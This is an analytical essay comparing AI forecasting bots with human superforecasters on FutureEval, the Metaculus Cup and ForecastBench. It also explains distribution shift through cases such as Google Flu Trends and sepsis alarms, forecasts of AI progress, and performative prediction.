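FutureEval provides the fairest live comparison, because people and machines answer the same questions over the same period. In spring 2026, 173 forecasting bots competed on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten of Metaculus's Pro Forecasters answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. Metaculus then formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the remaining questions, so that a bot could not be selected because of luck on the 99. It combined each team's forecasts into one per question, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

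For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome, minus 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the Pros gave to it. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The average scores in the table come from Metaculus and, for the summer, from Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The last column converts each score into the probability the bots would have given to the actual outcome if the Pros had given it 50%.

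| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 45% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 46% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 42% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (implied by the p-value) | 49.9% |

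The bots closed nearly all of the gap in about a year. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time, not that there is a 93.5% chance the teams are equally good. The p-value also implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could still have a modest advantage. The change from spring to summer is much too small to distinguish from luck.

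In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027. A team of the ten best bots roughly matched them about a year earlier than projected. However, most users consult one system, and the best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the Pro team. In the summer, four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Adding weaker systems did not help, as a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

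The average also depends on relatively few questions. In spring the Pros did better on 64% of questions, but the bots nearly matched their average by winning some of the others by larger margins. Metaculus does not require bots to update their forecasts in these tournaments, so FutureEval provides little evidence of how well a system responds to news.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup rewards updating forecasts, because entrants earn the most points by staying closest to the truth for longest. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, out of hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on the MV Hondius.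 The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

This shows that the best bots can beat a large field of keen human forecasters, but the world's best forecasters may not have entered. Luck also plays a large part in the top rankings. In the spring cup, which had about fifty questions, humans came first and second and an AI from Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten judged humans and AI to be statistically tied. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen, calls these wins "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

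The scoring may also favor bots because, unlike people with jobs, they can check every question all day. Constant checking is useful in a real-time advisor, but it is different from better judgment.

### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made the best-known claim of this kind in July 2026. ForecastBench is the institute's own benchmark. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which the institute generates from templates and data such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

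Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the best of them, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it. The institute says the results fit equal accuracy better than AI being ahead.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's public data, found that 39 superforecasters gave forecasts once, on 21 July 2024. The AI systems answered different questions, from other rounds. To compare the two groups, the institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions. On a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price.

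Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing constantly improving systems with a two-year-old measurement of human performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the outcome, but the institute also admits that its own comparison becomes less reliable with time. People may not have become much better at forecasting since 2024, but developers now know which data series the questions use, and the superforecasters had no such chance to prepare.

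The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but it does not appear to have published any results by early December. For now, FutureEval is the best check because its Pros answer the same questions as the bots. It also points to near-parity. In July, Good Judgment cited the Pros' large leads in Metaculus's tournaments as evidence against parity, but that evidence is now out of date. In September, Wilson (2026) reported the much closer spring result in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

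### Forecasters working alone, and questions a database can answer

Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and under time pressure. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* says each question averaged about eight forecasters, while even the company's most basic commissions usually have at least 16, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives. It also cites a randomized trial in which teams consistently beat individuals.

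None of the three comparisons resolves this objection. Even the Pro "team" in FutureEval is a combination of individual forecasts, so superforecasters who discuss a question and update their answers may still be better than any current system. But such a group may be impractical for urgent decisions. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, compared with minutes and a few dollars for an AI system.

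The objection about databases is partly right, because an AI system can easily look up a long series and calculate a base rate. The institute agrees that dataset questions may favour machines. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only those questions. Good Judgment notes that some market questions resemble dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

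FutureEval's results weakly support the complaint. In spring the bots beat the Pros by 3.47 points on numeric questions but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice questions. There were only nine multiple-choice questions and 21 numeric ones, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

Many of the market questions were also nearly settled. Dominus found that half had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A good score on these questions is little evidence that a system can anticipate surprises.

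### Whether the systems copy the market

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers this significant because such questions often require judgment about one-off events. However, the institute gives entrants a recent market price with each question, so a system can do fairly well by repeating that price. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came very close to doing this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

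Dominus worked out what a pure copier would score. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100:

index = 100 × (1 − √(*C* + *d*))

Here *C* is the average Brier score of market prices on the day forecasts are due, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. The difference *d* is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's, so a forecaster who beats the market has a negative *d*. Entrants receive a price that is ten days old by the due date and slightly less accurate than the price on that day, so a forecaster who copies it has a *d* of 0.0076.

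| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price supplied | 70.9 |
| Repeating the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the price, the baseline models did little better than always answering 50%, and when they had it, they would have done better to submit it unchanged. The tournament entries had search tools, which the baseline models lack, but 442 of the 527 entries were still significantly less accurate than the price supplied. None was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

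Copying alone cannot explain Cassi's score, which is higher than either price would earn. Luck might explain part of it, since the top entry among hundreds is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Without the correction, the p-value against the market is 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference group all along. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for its high score, presumably on many of the same questions.

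The superforecasters also saw the market prices for all 90 of their market questions, so neither side was forecasting without that information. Dominus warns that a forecast close to the price does not prove that a system copied it. Whether a system copies prices or forecasts independently matters most to a user when no market exists, which is likely in the first hours of an unexpected crisis.

Trading profits are better evidence of independent judgment, since a forecaster that only repeats the market price earns nothing. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch gained 6% in about three months by betting $100,000 where its AI disagreed with the market. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and with so many traders, some will do extremely well by luck. The 6% is hard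 to judge without knowing how much risk FutureSearch took.

The Financial Times compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, using a backtest that started in November 2024 and had controls on what the AI could know. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market, and the AI wrote in its explanation for April 2026 that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, the superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI fell below 90% for a time.

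That advantage is small. A forecast of 92% for an event that happens has a Brier score of only 0.0064. The Fed normally meets eight times a year, so the test covers fewer than 20 decisions.

Good Judgment's example from 2023 is more relevant to unforeseen events. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, futures prices moved sharply towards implying that the Fed would stop raising rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. An AI system that relies on market prices would probably have moved with the market, but the comparison didn't include one. Good Judgment also chose an episode in which its own forecasters did well.

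### What would happen if we acted

ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, so it cannot test whether a system gives a sensible range for a quantity a decision-maker may need to know, such as how high a river will rise. The institute planned to add questions with ranges in autumn 2026.

People also want to know what will happen if they act, which is harder to forecast. This requires a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as a stock market crash if the opposition wins an election. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026, after talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, that the institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the concept.

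Today's systems may be better. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement and think AI is still worse at this than top superforecasters, but they would not guess how it compares with an average smart person. They hope to have a better measure within a few months. FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen already offer conditional forecasts to customers.

Conditional forecasts are also difficult to check, because only one course of events happens. If officials evacuate a valley, nobody finds out how many residents would have died if they had stayed. Prediction markets provide few conditional forecasts for comparison, partly because they have to refund bets whenever the condition is not met.

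Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who is choosing an action. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of forecasting the economy after an election. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the economy has a 50% chance of being bad before the vote. The opposition wins 80% of elections in a bad economy and 40% in a good one. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 60% chance of staying bad the next year, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad.

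The probability of a bad economy next year is then 47% if the opposition wins and 30% if it loses. Both forecasts are right, even though the election result has no effect on the economy. They differ because a bad economy makes an opposition win more likely and also tends to last. Statisticians write the conditional probability as *P*(*Y* | *X*) and the causal one, where someone makes *X* happen, as *P*(*Y* | do(*X*)). An advisor that confused the two could recommend a harmful action or warn against a harmless one.

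A forecaster can correct for this by comparing only cases with the same background conditions. Among elections held in a bad economy, the chance of a bad economy the next year is 60% whichever side wins. Real cases involve many such background factors, and ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel to forecast. An AI system could forecast them all at modest cost. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out an important factor, which is most likely in an unfamiliar situation.

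The institute is using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, and play on from both versions many times. They can then compare the AI's forecast with the true effect of the change, which is the difference between the two sets of outcomes. Astral Codex Ten gives no results from this test.

Freeciv is easier to predict than the real world, so the researchers are mainly interested in how much accuracy AI systems lose when they move from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones. They hope this loss is similar in the game and in reality, but it might not be, because a game has fixed rules that a model can learn, while in a real crisis people may not know which causes matter. A system that fails in Freeciv would therefore be a poor choice for advising on real decisions, but success in the game would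 not be enough reason to trust it.

### Horizons of years and rare disasters

Live tests mostly cover short horizons because researchers can't score a forecast until the outcome is known. They can't score FutureSearch's 7% forecast about colds until 2040, for example. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and FutureEval's spring questions all resolved by May. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but as of April 2026 most of its resolved questions were among those with the shortest horizons.

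AI forecasters that match humans over a few months may not match them over several years, since differences between forecasters could grow over longer periods. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, as described by Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an advantage over periods of years, but AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this rigorously.

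According to Astral Codex Ten, an ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and have it forecast them. Ye and colleagues cite two teams that have trained models from scratch on text from restricted periods. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1990 could forecast the next 25 years, and researchers could score its forecasts immediately. But it would have much less text to learn from than today's models, so if it forecast poorly, today's models might still do better.

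Forecasts of rare disasters are difficult to test, however far ahead they are made. Suppose a tournament has 100 unrelated questions, each about a disaster with a true probability of 1%. There is a 37% chance that none happens, and in that case a forecaster who answers 0.1% every time scores better than one who correctly answers 1%. A tournament of this size therefore cannot reliably show which forecaster to trust, even though a tenfold difference in risk could change whether a town should be evacuated.

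Wars, price shocks and bank failures can trigger one another, so a thousand forecasting questions about such disasters from one calm year may contain little more information about a model's accuracy than a few dozen.

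## Why accuracy falls when conditions change

A second weakness of a record from a calm year is that conditions may change after it ends. These changes, called distribution shift, take several forms, and some are much easier to correct than others.

Write *x* for what an advisor observes, such as a patient's vital signs, and *y* for the outcome, such as sepsis. The joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) is how often each combination occurs, and it splits into two factors:

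*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is how common each kind of patient is, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the chance of sepsis for a patient of that kind. A forecasting model estimates *p*(*y* | *x*) from old cases. The joint distribution also equals *p*(*y*) × *p*(*x* | *y*), where *p*(*y*) is the base rate and *p*(*x* | *y*) describes how patients with and without sepsis look. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) describes a popular classification of shifts based on these factors.

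| What changes | What stays the same | Example | Correctable without new outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs, *p*(*x*) (covariate shift) | *p*(*y* \| *x*) | A hospital starts to admit many more people over 80 | Yes, if the old data include similar people |
| The base rate, *p*(*y*) (label shift) | *p*(*x* \| *y*) | Flu becomes more common, with the same symptoms | Yes, if someone knows or can estimate the new rate |
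| The relation between inputs and outcome (concept shift) | Often *p*(*x*) | A country that used to mass troops before attacking now does it as a bluff | No |

### Changes in the inputs

Suppose 10% of the patients in a hospital's records are over 80, and the share rises to 40% after a nursing home opens nearby. If the risk for a given age and state of health stays the same, a perfect model would need no correction, but a real one may do badly because errors on patients over 80 had little effect on its score in training. Developers can retrain it on the old records, giving each patient over 80 a weight of 4 (40/10) and everyone else a weight of 2/3 (60/90). They can do this without knowing what happened to any of the new patients.

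Real inputs have dozens of features, so the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calculates the weights by training a second model to tell old cases from new ones. Old cases that closely resemble the new ones get more weight. The method requires that every kind of new case had some chance of appearing in the old data, so it can't help with gray swans.

### Changes in the base rate

Suppose a calibrated model gives a patient a 50% chance of sepsis in an intensive care unit where 10% of patients have it. The hospital then uses the model on a general ward where 1% of patients have sepsis. If patients with sepsis look the same in both places, and so do patients without it, the vital signs are equally strong evidence in both.

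A base rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and the forecast of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, so the evidence multiplied the odds by nine. On the ward, the starting odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by nine gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. In general, if the base rate goes from *b* to *b*′,

new odds = old odds × [*b*′/(1 − *b*′)] ÷ [*b*/(1 − *b*)]

*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) credits this correction to Saerens and colleagues and extends it to other kinds of shift. Without the correction, a doctor on the ward would overestimate the risk sixfold. The AUC would not reveal the error, because the model still ranks the patients in the same order.

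The hospital can estimate the new base rate from the alarms alone. If an alarm catches 90% of cases and goes off for 5% of other patients, the base rate is (*a* − 5%)/85%, where *a* is the share of all patients who set it off. An alarm rate of 5.85% therefore implies a base rate of 1%. But a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can badly distort the estimate. If the base rate is 1% but the ward's false-positive rate is really 6%, the alarm rate will be 6.84% and the formula will give a base rate of 2.2%, more than double the true rate.

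*Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) links label shift to cases where the outcome causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. A disease can become more common without changing its symptoms. When the inputs cause the outcome, as rain causes floods, the probability of the outcome given the inputs, *p*(*y* | *x*), is more likely to stay fixed.

### Changes in the relation between inputs and outcome

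Suppose fighting used to follow a certain pattern of troop movements 80% of the time. A new government then starts to use the same movements as a bluff, and the true figure falls to 20%. A system that forecasts 80% was perfectly calibrated before the change, but if it keeps forecasting 80%, its average Brier score in these cases rises from 0.16 to 0.52, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The movements look the same as before, so analysts can't detect the change until they see some outcomes. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes this kind of shift as hard to adapt to because the relation has changed in an unknown way.

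A model's past accuracy, however long the record, does not guarantee that it will stay accurate when conditions change. The model relies on a relation found in past data, but those data are equally consistent with the relation continuing or reversing, and the model will succeed only if it continues. The only reason to expect the relation to last is some understanding of why it held.

A system's overall score may barely change when it starts getting military build-ups wrong. If build-ups are 2% of all cases and the system's Brier score on the rest is 0.05, its overall score worsens from 0.052 to 0.059. A manager who checks only the overall score could easily miss the problem.

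### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its engineers took 50 million common search queries and kept the 45 that had best matched official figures in earlier years. The official figures took one to two weeks to appear, while Google's took about a day.

The H1N1 pandemic reached the United States the following spring. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), by a team mostly from Google, compared the original model with the official figures.

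| Period | Correlation with official figures | Typical error (percentage points of visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 0.906 | 0.6 |
| Whole pandemic period, March–December 2009 | 0.912 | 1.8 |
| First wave, March–August | 0.290 | 0.8 |
| Second wave, August–December | 0.916 | 2.3 |

The model's correlation was slightly higher over the whole pandemic than before it. The second wave was larger and dominates the calculation, so the failure in the first wave is not visible in that figure. Correlation also measures only whether two series rise and fall together, so it did not reflect the tripling of the typical error.

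Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, added up the illness above the normal seasonal level in each week of the first wave. The official total was 10.3 and Google's was 0.3, so the model missed 97% of the excess illness. They found that Google's estimates still followed the wave's ups and downs closely, perhaps because they included the two weeks of heaviest news coverage, which Cook's team left out. But an official watching the estimates would have seen almost no outbreak.

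The relationship between illness and searching had changed. Searches about complications, including the misspelling "pnumonia", made up 42% of the original model's search volume, and people made fewer of them than before for the same amount of illness. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the official figures well. The model was also built only on data from seasonal outbreaks, and people may search differently when they fall ill in spring.

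Google released a retrained model on 24 September 2009. Cook and colleagues report that its correlation in the first wave was 0.945, but its training data included that wave, so the figure is weak evidence of how it would have performed live. In live use that autumn, the model captured about three-quarters of the excess illness.

In the winter of 2012–13, Google Flu Trends erred in the other direction. It estimated a peak of 10.6% of doctor visits, when the official figure was 6.1%, and put the peak three weeks late. One explanation, reported in *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, is that news about flu led people to search for it. Google recalibrated the model again for the next season, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

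### Sepsis alarms when COVID-19 arrived

The COVID-19 pandemic similarly disrupted the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, but total daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts.

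The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many of their healthier patients. If that had been the only change and every patient who set off an alert had stayed, the share of patients with alerts would have risen only to 14%. The other 400 or so alerts a day must have come from new or sicker patients.

The study did not measure accuracy, and those alerts may have been correct, since many of the patients were gravely ill. But an analyst who assumed that only the base rate had changed could have badly misjudged how common sepsis was. With the alarm from the earlier example, an increase in alerts from 9% to 21% of patients would then imply that sepsis had quadrupled, from 4.7% of patients to 18.8%. The same increase could come from a new virus that produces similar vital signs. Even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong response, because many hospitals designed their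 sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

Models lose accuracy even without a pandemic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010, on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 admissions, 11 of which involved sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had for patients from 2008–2010.

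### How a language model's knowledge ages

A language model's training data contain nothing about events after a cutoff date. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) measured how this affects accuracy in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, using Daily Oracle, a set of 31,510 questions that language models wrote from news articles published between 2020 and 2024. Without access to news, the average accuracy of the models tested fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, where guessing gets 50%. On multiple-choice questions with four options, it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%.

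The table gives the multiple-choice accuracy of three of the models.

| Model | Training data end | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 71% | 71% | 67% | 56% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 77% | 78% | 74% | 69% | 62% |

Much of this decline reflects a shift from recall to forecasting, since the answers to the older questions may have been in the models' training data. Accuracy starts to fall before the cutoff, probably because the training data contain less about recent events. Refusals also count as wrong answers. Mixtral-8x7B refused so often that it scored only 36% on the true-or-false questions from 2024, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

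Giving the models recent articles helped but did not stop the decline. Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with articles from before its own cutoff than with none. Most models also declined somewhat when given the article that contained the answer. Dai and colleagues conclude that search alone isn't enough because the models' internal representations were out of date. The test can't rule out that the later articles were also harder to read or produced harder questions.

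All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Search made a large difference in Bridgewater's live test of a newer system. An advisor with good search may therefore lose much less accuracy than Daily Oracle suggests, if someone has already reported what changed.

### Forecasts of AI progress

A base rate, like a model, can go out of date. It is a good starting point only while the process that produced the past cases continues. AI progress is the best-documented case in which skilled forecasters may have relied on base rates for too long.

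In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity and some nearer-term events, including when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

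Their overall accuracy hid this. On the 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue", did at least as well as individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that did not happen.

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) says he forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel he had joined, but the score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Astral Codex Ten reports that in early summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that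 year. These are a handful of famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September, but mathematicians have not yet formally validated it.

Some experts see no flaw in the method. Even a calibrated forecaster is sometimes surprised, and AI capabilities tend to advance together, so a long list of misses may be a single error counted many times. The superforecasters' 2022 probabilities imply about a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four AI outcomes happening if the outcomes were independent, but a 1-in-43 chance if they were as closely linked as possible. On this view, forecasters had bad luck once and should not expect to keep underestimating AI.

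Others think superforecasters' usual method is poorly suited to predicting AI progress. Superforecasters typically start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly for present circumstances. People who reasoned from a big idea, such as that more computing power reliably produces more capable models, predicted AI progress better, although this style usually does worse on other subjects. AI systems that make forecasts may share the superforecasters' weakness. Telling the Future describes their ability to ground almost every part of a forecast in explicit base rates as a great advantage, but it is only an advantage when the base rates still apply.

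Correlated errors can explain many misses in one period, but they are a weaker explanation for new misses after forecasters have seen the old ones. The August 2025 panel knew about the Olympiad result, yet its forecasts were too low again. This makes a flaw in the method more likely, although two or three periods are a small sample and Todd chose which forecasts to discuss.

Forecasters do not always underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people, mostly followers of AI news, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated the result on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, predicting 88% when it was 81%. But they expected only $16 billion of annualized revenue from three leading AI companies, and it reached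 $30.4 billion. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded an earlier survey of AI experts on 32 milestones and judged it "just right" overall. Forecasters in 2022 were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Todd's account of his own errors suggests a more specific fault. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would continue on the faster trend it had followed since 2024 or return to the older one, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the two, matching neither. A forecast with a separate range for each trend would have been more useful to a planner.

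Users can't fix this by telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that the forecaster then raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what the assumption implies.

### Remedies and how long they take

Hospitals can monitor a model's inputs and alarm counts within days. Some models also flag unfamiliar inputs themselves. For example, the sepsis model in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) marks unfamiliar patients as indeterminate. Monitoring accuracy takes longer because it requires patients' outcomes. Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients a day, 1% have sepsis, and the share of cases that its alarm catches falls from 90% to 60%. The hospital could investigate whenever the alarm catches 14 or fewer of the last 20 cases. This rule would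 detect the fall about 87% of the time, and if nothing had changed, it would have only a 1% chance of a false alert in any 20 cases. However, the hospital would need nearly three weeks to see 20 cases.

Switching off a failing system is quick once someone decides to do it, as Michigan did, but staff then lose any correct alarms it was still giving.

Retraining requires enough outcomes from the new conditions, then time to build and test the model. Google's retrained flu model arrived nearly six months into the pandemic period, after the first wave had ended and about a month before the second peaked. Retraining also prepares a model for the last shock, which may not resemble the next one, as Google found in 2012. For language models, Dai and colleagues recommend continuous training on new text. This shortens the delay, but there is still almost nothing to train on when a crisis begins.

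Reweighting can be done before outcomes are known, but it needs a sample of new inputs. In the intensive care study, researchers trained a model on patients from 2008–2016, then adapted it using a method related to reweighting and 1,500 admissions from 2017–2019, without using their outcomes. The adapted model missed about as many sepsis cases as a model trained on 2008–2016 alone. A unit with ten admissions a day would need five months to collect 1,500.

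A model of the underlying causes can work from the first day that conditions change, if it represents the causes that matter. Physics-based weather models can do this for some record-breaking weather, because the equations of motion still hold when the temperature passes its old maximum. But understanding the mechanism takes years of work, which few people can do after a crisis has started.

A model based on the right causes can still give a poor forecast. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would match human abilities by comparing the growth of computing power with the amount such an AI might need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says the report correctly identified what would drive progress, but that its central date, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late. That judgment is provisional because nobody yet knows the true date. In 2023 Tom Davidson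 added the missing possibility that AI could speed up its own development, and the median date moved from 2053 to 2043.

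## When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

The shifts described so far had outside causes, such as a new virus or a new government. An advisor can also cause a shift, because people act on its forecasts. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, borrow a distinction from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. A forecast of rain has no effect on the rain, but a forecast that oil will rise by $20 next week can make traders buy at once and push the price even higher. Many disasters involve both kinds of forecast. Evacuating a coast does not change the hurricane's path, so evaluators can score the track forecast as usual, but the number of deaths depends on who left.

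*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make the forecast wrong. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), recounts how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in the 1950s that if the outcome changes continuously with the published forecast, at least one forecast will come true after publication. That forecast may still be a bad one to publish.

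### Why a stable model need not be a good one

Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with *D*(*θ*), the distribution that results when people use a model with parameters *θ*. If ℓ(*z*; *θ*) is the model's loss on a case *z*, its performative risk is

PR(*θ*) = average of ℓ(*z*; *θ*) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

A model is stable if it fits the data generated by its own use at least as well as any other model would. Retraining it on those data returns the same model, so developers who keep retraining may end up with a stable model.

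*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) shows why updating a risk model after doctors start using its scores can be bad for patients. In its example, a patient has a 50% risk of a blood clot without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment, and doctors treat in proportion to the risk score. Suppose treatment reaches full strength at a score of 60%. The first model, trained before anyone used the scores, correctly gives 50%. Doctors respond with five-sixths of the full treatment, and the risk drops to 17%. The retrained model therefore gives 17%, doctors treat lightly, and the risk rises to 39%. Further rounds give 24%, 34% and 27%, and the score settles at 30%.

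| Score shown to doctors | Risk after they respond | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (stable) | 30% | 0.210 |
| 36% (lowest performative risk) | 26% | 0.202 |
| 50% (true risk without treatment) | 17% | 0.250 |
| 60% (prompts full treatment) | 10% | 0.340 |

The stable score is perfectly calibrated and has a better Brier score than the original 50%, but 300 patients in 1,000 have a clot instead of 167. Full treatment may not be best either, since drugs have side effects. To weigh those, doctors need to know the risk without treatment, which the stable model no longer shows. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

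Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. Here *ε* measures how far the data move when the model changes, *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and *β* measures how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the data. Retraining may not settle if this condition fails. In the example, if doctors reached full treatment at a score of 30%, successive models would swing between 10% and 37% forever.

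### Prevented events that look like false alarms

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will go into septic shock under usual care. An alarm flags 280 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat everyone it flags and prevent 60 of the 80 cases.

| | Staff cannot see the alarm | Staff act on the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who go into shock | 80 of 280 | 20 of 280 |
| Unflagged patients who go into shock | 20 of 720 | 20 of 720 |
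| Share of alarms that look true | 29% | 7% |
| Share of shock cases that the alarm seems to catch | 80% | 50% |

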